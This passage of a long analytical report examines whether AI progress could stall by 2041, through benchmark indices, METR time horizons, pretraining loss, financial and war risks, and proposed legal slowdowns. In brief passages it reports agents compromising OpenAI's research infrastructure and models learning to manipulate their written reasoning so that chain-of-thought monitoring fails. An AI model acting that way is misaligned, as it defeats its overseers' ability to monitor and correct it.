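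The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated it to April 2024 on the ECI, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. It found that progress sped up by 90 per cent on the ECI but by only 40 per cent on the time horizon.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. Most people can picture an hour's work, whereas a point on the ECI means little to anyone outside the field. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a job, which the model may finish in minutes.

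No single benchmark could measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two extremes: 66 single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, and a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Between them lies a collection of longer software tasks called HCAST. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

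chance of success = σ(slope × (ln horizon − ln task length))

This is almost the same formula as Epoch AI's, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of human working time. If the slope is 1, the predicted success rate is horizon ÷ (horizon + task length). A model with a four-hour horizon then succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's highest figures from the first months of 2026, about 17 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 per cent, are in nearly the same ratio.

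Growth in these units has been very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months is a little over threefold growth a year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute.

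The estimates have become much less precise as the models have improved. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR can locate a horizon only if a model succeeds on easier tasks and fails on harder ones, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR has few tasks above about 16 hours, so estimates in that range depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

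Lewis gives two examples of how fragile the long estimates are. Across METR's tasks, a model's horizon doubles when the share of tasks it solves rises by about six percentage points, so a few flawed tasks can change the estimate substantially. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the extra passes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops below 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

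Estimates for the newest models rely on extrapolation. Todd used scores on Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR is less precise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The horizon data thus rule out a plateau up to early 2026, but they can't show whether growth since then has been fourfold or tenfold a year.

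### Pretraining loss

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models reach the top score. Loss does not have this limit, because even a very strong model can usually predict text a little better. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

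GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, which raised that probability to 40 per cent. Nearly three years later, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4's level. The loss then fell steeply. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same sample and got 0.819, which it described as similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, for a probability of 47 per cent, and an unreleased model from November has an even lower loss. OpenAI expects further new abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones.

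Between March 2023 and December 2025, the loss hardly changed, but the ECI of OpenAI's main models rose from 126 to 153, and their time horizon rose roughly ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. An observer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that progress had stalled.

The loss did not reflect this progress because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning begins. In 2026 the loss began to fall, but the ECI stayed close to its existing trend line, at least until June. Either the gains from better pretraining replaced shrinking gains from reinforcement learning, or the index responds too slowly or too crudely to show the pretraining gains.

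### Equal loss, unequal ability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. The best evidence is that models such as GPT-4o and o3 differ greatly in ability despite having almost equal loss. IT之家 also gives figures for o1, and Epoch AI's index ranks the models in the same order.

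| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss still matters despite these comparisons. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores about ten points higher. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both add to ability, so a flat loss curve means that one source of progress has paused. Nobody has published evidence on how far reinforcement learning alone could have raised the ability of a model with GPT-4's loss, because pretraining began to improve again before the gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

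Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this is unlikely but possible. The newsletter also raises the concern that OpenAI used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from GPT-4o on and may not have corrected the figures for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token contains more to predict, and the loss per token rises by about 5 per cent, for example from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the model is just as good. The change could therefore have hidden a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though it wouldn't explain why the loss stayed flat afterwards if later models kept the new tokenizer.

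Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it had access to the same sample and used the same tokenizer.

Nobody knows how high the floor in the scaling law is. Suppose the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.4, the model has removed 29 per cent of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.7, it has removed 71 per cent, and pretraining can remove little more. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small improvement in loss to bring a larger gain in ability. If so, the loss would level off during some of the most important progress, and the curve would look the same as if the method had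 stopped working.

### A scale without a natural unit

To say that AI is speeding up or slowing down, researchers need a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's, where going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 31. Lewis argues that they don't have one. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50 per cent better.

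The ECI and the time horizon illustrate the difficulty because they measure nearly the same thing on different scales. By a rule of thumb that Naam reports, five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A steady rise of 14 ECI points a year therefore means 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or sevenfold growth, each year. The same progress appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the horizon would double every ten months instead of about every four.

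Taking either chart literally leads to odd conclusions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the growth may be exponential because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets steadily harder. A model that improves at a steady rate would then have an exponentially growing horizon. One could argue that a model that can do tasks twice as long may well be twice as useful, because employers pay for labour by the hour, but that claim would need economic evidence.

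Epoch AI's ECI also depends on the convenient assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, stretched or shifted. Other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis found that replacing each score with the model's rank gives nearly the same picture, with a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks don't measure ability in equal steps, since a company that released a hundred slightly different models would add a hundred places to the scale.

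This objection also applies to the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The benchmarks released since then separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If Epoch AI's formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached the newer tests. METR's data may have the same problem. The share of tasks that models solve begins to rise faster once they can solve the easiest quarter, which is roughly where the single-step tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. The longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because errors compound over many steps.

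Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. It fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark whose composition didn't change in this way. But it doesn't explain advances outside the benchmarks, such as the proofs of 2026, and it can't be used to estimate how much of the measured speed-up is false. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon should still be treated as weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

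The lack of a unit is a much smaller problem for detecting a stall than for detecting a slowdown. If ability stops changing, every scale that puts models in the right order will show a flat line. Scores also go flat on a test that models have nearly mastered, even if their ability is still improving. With a slowdown, someone can always choose a scale on which the same models improved at a constant rate. Claims that progress has "halved" or "doubled" therefore need a stated measure, because a different measure may give a different answer.

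### Tests and ordinary work

Even a perfect scale would measure only performance on the tests, and most tests use self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a definite answer. Lee notes that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks, involve other people and change partway through. Sometimes nobody is sure whether the result is good.

Data from inside the AI companies now give some idea of the gap between benchmark results and real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared the predicted and actual length of tasks that AI models complete with 80 per cent success. On tasks from the companies' own work, this length was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The lengths predicted from ECI scores were about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

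Several differences could produce a gap of this size. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, but a company's researchers know their own systems. In one comparison, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast at maintaining METR's own code as the people METR usually timed. A job that counts as ten hours on the benchmark could therefore count as one hour inside the company. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison was also extrapolated from the ECI, not measured.

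Failures unrelated to a task's length, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions or broken tools, also shorten the 80 per cent horizon. With the simple curve above, that horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. It drops to an eighth if a further 10 per cent of tasks fail at every length, and to a sixteenth if 15 per cent do. At 20 per cent, even the shortest task falls short of 80 per cent. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but nobody knows exactly how common they are. A very short horizon at 80 per cent may therefore reflect problems in the workplace as much as a weak model, though a company that wants to replace staff has to deal with those problems either way.

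If the gap stayed at 33 times, ordinary work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. More worryingly, Naam finds that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. Progress in useful ability may be slowing without the benchmarks showing it. But researchers may also have given their agents vaguer and harder jobs as the agents improved, and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

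Researchers have also studied ordinary work by timing people with and without AI. In METR's first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval, 2 to 39 per cent longer), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. On METR's benchmark at about the same time, the best of these models had a horizon of roughly an hour, so a horizon of that length did not guarantee that a model would help an expert working on familiar code.

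METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents data from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent sooner to 9 per cent later. Newly recruited developers finished about 4 per cent sooner, with an interval from 15 per cent sooner to 9 per cent later. Both intervals include zero, but both results probably understate the benefit because developers held back some tasks. The change between the trials suggests improvement, but it is much smaller than the growth in time horizons over the same months, and neither trial tested the agents of late 2026.

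### Early and late signs of a stall

Developers would see a stall before anyone else, because they know a model's loss when pretraining ends and can test the model long before they release it. thezvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not really sped up, apart from one jump, but that this argument no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. METR counted unreleased models in its assessment of Anthropic, but outsiders normally have to wait for a release. If a company holds back its best model, its public results can also look flat while progress continues.

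A flat loss curve alone would be weak evidence of a stall, because it would have given a false alarm from 2023 to 2025. A more convincing early sign would be several new models in a row that had no lower loss and no greater ability, even though their developer had used much more compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need the loss, the compute for each stage and the test scores to recognise this. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish the loss, but not all three.

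Of the public measures, the ECI would probably show a slowdown first. Epoch AI publishes a range in which the next record-setting model should score if the trend continues, and the lower edge of that range is three to four points below the central line. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a complete stall would show after about three months, and a return to the older rate of 6 points a year would show after nearly six. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored close to the line in June 2026, and the lower edge reached its score on 17 September. If a later model had then beaten that score by only a fraction of a point, it would have been a first warning, though about one model in twenty should fall below the range by chance. Before treating a low score as evidence of a stall or a slowdown, researchers would also need to check that the benchmarks still contained enough questions that the best models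 could not answer.

Unless METR adds many longer tasks, time horizons would confirm a stall only long after it began. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, so a stall could last more than a year before it could be distinguished from measurement noise. OpenAI's monthly figures on its own agents could reveal a stall in real work sooner, provided the company keeps the method and the mix of tasks steady. Developer trials are slower. METR published its first one five months after the release of the newest model that most participants used. Its second did not settle whether AI saved any time.

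## Slowdowns caused by investors, conflict or political choice

A bond market downturn, a conflict in the Taiwan Strait or a law passed by Congress could cut off the money, chips or permission needed to train new models, even while the methods were still working well. Benchmark scores and loss curves would not help predict such a slowdown. Its effect on AI progress by 2041 would depend on how long it lasted and whether developers could make up for the lost time afterwards.

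### How a loss of confidence would reach the models

Companies commit to data centres years before they know what the computing will earn. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in late October 2026. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of them for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. Each company reports these figures differently, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres.

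The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 the investment AI companies needed outgrew the cash their businesses produced. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow: they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in, and lenders and shareholders supply the difference. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts their total financial exposure, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, above $4 trillion.

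Borrowing on this scale makes the growth of compute depend on how much investors and lenders expect AI to earn. If customers' spending on AI grew more slowly than investors had forecast, share prices would fall, lenders would charge more interest, and some planned data centres would no longer look profitable. Companies would cancel what they could. They would still owe rent on buildings they had leased, but they could delay buying chips for them. Sites already under construction would open anyway, so compute might keep growing quickly for another year or so before developers felt the shortage.

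Circular financing could make the fall steeper. Typically, a technology company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's products, so bad news about either hurts both. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

If spending on chips halved and stayed at that level for two years, the world's AI computing capacity would end up roughly 15 months behind where its recent growth would have taken it. This assumes that no chips wear out and that a dollar still buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. Capacity would then double over the two years, whereas at its recent pace of 2.6-fold a year it would have grown nearly sevenfold. If progress depended only on compute, AI abilities would improve over those two years at a little over a third of their former rate.

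The strongest developers might lose less than that, because they could rent chips cheaply from companies that had failed. But OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors, and a crash that began with doubts about AI's earnings would hit them early.

### What a crash would cost

Bank of England staff have modelled a hypothetical crash in which investors lower their estimates of AI's productivity and profits. US share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay on their debts rises by 3.5 percentage points. Britain has few large AI companies, yet its GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit causes about half of the fall in GDP, and lower share prices cause about 36 per cent of it. The S&P 500 index of large US companies makes up around half the value of the world's shares, so a 45 per cent fall in the index would wipe out about 22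 per cent of that value even if all other shares held steady.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also includes a scenario in which AI investment drops sharply. The drop lowers world GDP by 1.1 per cent by 2028 and US output by 1.8 per cent, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this was unlikely to slow growth to the level of a global recession. The Bank of England found that UK banks had already passed stress tests covering damage on the scale of its own scenario.

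Doubts about AI companies pushed major share indices down by about 4 to 6 per cent in the three months to late November, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, but the fall hardly spread to other markets. A fall ten times as large could have very different effects, because hedge funds that have bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell as prices dropped.

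The same shock would also do more damage in a few years' time. At the end of 2025 the five largest data-centre builders accounted for 3 per cent of outstanding US investment-grade debt, but they issued more than 15 per cent of the new debt in the first months of 2026. Between December 2025 and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast of these companies' investment in 2028 from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. A stall in AI's abilities in 2030 would therefore put much more money at risk than one in 2026. It could also make itself worse by weakening the wider economy. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI investment has been offsetting the drag from the war in the Middle East. Without that investment, the businesses that buy AI would have less to spend.

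### The telecoms bust

Optimists often compare the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic grew quickly, but not quickly enough to pay for all of it. Share prices collapsed from 2000, and WorldCom, one of the largest operators, went bankrupt in 2002. Investors lost fortunes, but the crash did little to delay the technology, because the cables stayed in the ground and new owners bought them cheaply. The cables later carried the video and cloud services that the original investors had hoped for.

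AI data centres would leave behind less of lasting value than fibre networks. A fibre cable lasts for decades, and an operator can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. A chip loses its value much sooner. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, then after five years it buys more than five times as much, and a company with old chips has to compete with others that have bought new ones. The Bank of England calls the evidence on chip lifetimes mixed, because the current shortage has kept older chips in demand. A slump would end that shortage, although cheap old chips would still be useful for experiments.

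Most of the long-term debt so far has paid for buildings, power lines and grid connections, which would outlast the chips. But the Bank warns that even a building can go out of date if it cannot support the latest chips. JP Morgan estimates that the chips may need over $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Lenders may hesitate to provide it, because most prefer to lend for longer than a chip's useful life.

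AI would come out of a bust better than telecoms did in one respect, because training methods and finished models do not wear out. Whatever researchers learned during a slump would still be available when investment resumed. Catching up on compute would be harder, because chipmakers would have cancelled factories during the slump and new ones take years to build. A loss of confidence as severe as the Bank's scenario would therefore probably delay AI by one to three years, and developers would make up only part of that time soon afterwards. If investors stayed away for a decade, the delay could last past 2041. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index took until 2015 to regain its peak of March 2000.

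### Conflict and Taiwan's factories

Nvidia and Google design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading designs, mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or an invasion could stop exports within days. The Bank of England lists the concentration of chip supply in East Asia among the risks to AI's growth, and adds that a few companies often dominate highly specialised production.

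In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's contract chip factories after a permanent loss. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic for the most advanced chips. The company announced its first factory there in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, with the full help of its engineers in Taiwan. A war might leave replacement factories without those engineers.

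During a long war over Taiwan, existing data centres would keep running, so AI would not go backwards. But suppose that for four years the rest of the world could produce only a fifth as much computing power each year as was added worldwide in the past year. Total capacity would grow by about half, which would take only five months at the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year. Compute would end up more than three and a half years behind, and to catch up it would have to grow faster than that pace for some time. Better algorithms would make up for some of the shortage, particularly if AI systems could find them without many new experiments. Even so, such a war is the only event discussed here that could hold back every leading developer for years, whatever investors or governments wanted.

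The war in the Middle East has had a much weaker effect, through energy prices and interest rates. The IMF estimates that if the war kept oil above $130 a barrel through the first quarter of 2027, world growth that year would be half a percentage point lower. More expensive energy and borrowing raise the cost of data centres, which might delay some projects by months.

### A waiting period for new models

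Some of the people who run AI companies now want to slow down deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the frontier advances. He rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can build it safely.

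Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend.

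Research could continue during a waiting period because staff could keep using the previous model. If the new model lets them work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days sets their progress back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
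| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The first row is probably closest to conditions in 2026, because METR found that Anthropic's pace had only about doubled over several generations of models. With two new generations a year, even the 90-day rule would then reduce annual progress by only about a month. The rule would matter much more if the research feedback loop ran away, because making each model wait 90 days before it can help build the next would limit progress to about four generations a year, however fast the models work. This limit supports Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

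Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining should have an even smaller lasting effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use methods about 14 per cent more efficient, so the company recovers some of the lost progress. Amodei still calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

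### Limits tied to loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past it until they reach a specific safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The proposal does not set the first limit, but Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 before using them.

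Unlike a waiting period, this limit has no fixed length. It would last until researchers found a better way to monitor models, which could take months or years. The present method is getting worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports Pachocki's reasons, which are that models are learning to manipulate their written reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki also thinks safety research is unlikely to advance fast enough for pretraining to go as fast as it otherwise could.

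Enforcing the limit would be difficult because the losses of different companies' models are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from later training. A company that had reached the limit could therefore put its spare compute into reinforcement learning and keep improving its products. Pachocki acknowledges both problems, which is one reason the proposal includes other measurements. Hindustan Times also questions whether rivals would accept a shared cap, especially companies that let anyone download their models and Anthropic, which has public shareholders.

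Progress could recover quickly once the limit was lifted, because the supply of AI chips would have kept growing. At recent growth rates, the world would have 2.6 times as much AI compute after a one-year halt as it had at the start. If research on methods had also continued, the first new training run could be a much larger step than usual. A limit on only the largest models would therefore delay progress more than prevent it, and some of the delayed progress would come in a sudden jump, which the limit's supporters don't want.

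### Where OpenAI's restricted compute went

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 illustrate how a limit on one kind of model works in practice. The company discovered that agents had compromised the infrastructure its researchers use, so on 20 July it took a training service offline, and it later brought the service back with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, it imposed a second set of restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could then run Astra only in more secure environments.

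In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, so the total fell by about 2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and will shift to other uses.

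The episode covers one week at one company, and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, so it does not prove that restrictions are useless. If the aim was to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, moving the other work away from it was a success. But the restrictions did little to slow AI in general, because the displaced researchers could keep testing ideas on other models and apply the results to Astra later. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the second restriction. A rule meant to slow a whole company would have to cover its total compute or its research on methods, and both are harder for an inspector to check than a single model.

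### Objections from both sides

Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about whether it does too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that it gives officials a kill switch without explaining who would hold them accountable, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls its own regulator and uses the rules against competitors.

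Companies do have an interest in writing their own rules, and the cost of audits is a greater burden for a small developer than for Anthropic. But the waiting period is a poor tool for regulatory capture, because it applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leaders and gives the companies behind them time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, whereas an incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent after the essay appeared, but one day's trading is weak evidence of motives.

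The opposite complaint is that the plan is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, supports most of it but doubts that risk reports and tests would constrain a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another as its real policy. He adds that the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies have not received all the access they were promised. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. If enforced worldwide, such a ban would be the most lasting slowdown, because it would have no end date.

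*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, who also gives reasons for slowing down, thinks the best case for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

Competition from China limits how much any American rule could slow AI progress. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States slowed down, Chinese developers could take the lead after roughly that long, and the world's best models would then improve at China's pace. Catching up would take longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly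 if China had to advance the frontier on its own.

### Congress and the ballot box

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of which is law yet. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant to a slowdown because it would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028.

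The new Congress may not have enough votes to impose binding rules on AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 senators needed to bring it to a vote, since some leading Republicans also want rules. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures to pass more easily, such as security requirements for AI companies and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

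Public opinion favours more political restraint on AI. Wiblin cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly, 2 per cent say too slowly, and four in five want to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development. A serious accident could turn that opinion into votes within weeks, so the timing of political restraint is harder to predict than its direction.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so their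 complaint is mostly about the buildings, and many would presumably vote the same way if AI stopped improving.

A developer that loses a site can look for another. Starting again might delay a single project by as long as a new data centre takes to build, which is one to two years. It would delay the industry as a whole by only months, because companies build at many sites and other places want the investment. Britain, for example, has the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe, and the Bank of England is looking for ways to help finance them. The delay would grow if whole states, particularly those with the most spare electricity, followed the towns.

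## What forecasters expect by 2041, and how such forecasts have fared

Researchers have rarely asked forecasters directly whether AI will stall by 2041. They usually ask when AI will match people, and the answers put some limits on how likely a stall can be. Many shorter-term forecasts have already come due, with large errors in both directions.

### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research. About 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

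The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does reach that majority, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

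These years apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall forecast is later. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, reaching 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Drawing a straight line between the published dates gives about 24 per cent by 2041. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website open to anyone, expect general AI much sooner. Their combined estimate for the announcement of the first general AI system was August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters, according to a copy of the site that Longterm Wiki saved in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass a Turing test in which the questioner actively tries to expose the machine, show expertise in various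 fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. LEAP's definition includes no physical test, yet its date is about 18 years later. One likely reason is that Metaculus requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, whereas LEAP's AGI must beat strong professionals in every desk occupation, stay within a cost limit and convince most of the panel. The forecasters also differ, since people on Metaculus choose which questions to answer.

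In 2022, the Metaculus estimate was mid-2057. A year later it was October 2031, and over the next three years it moved later by only ten months.

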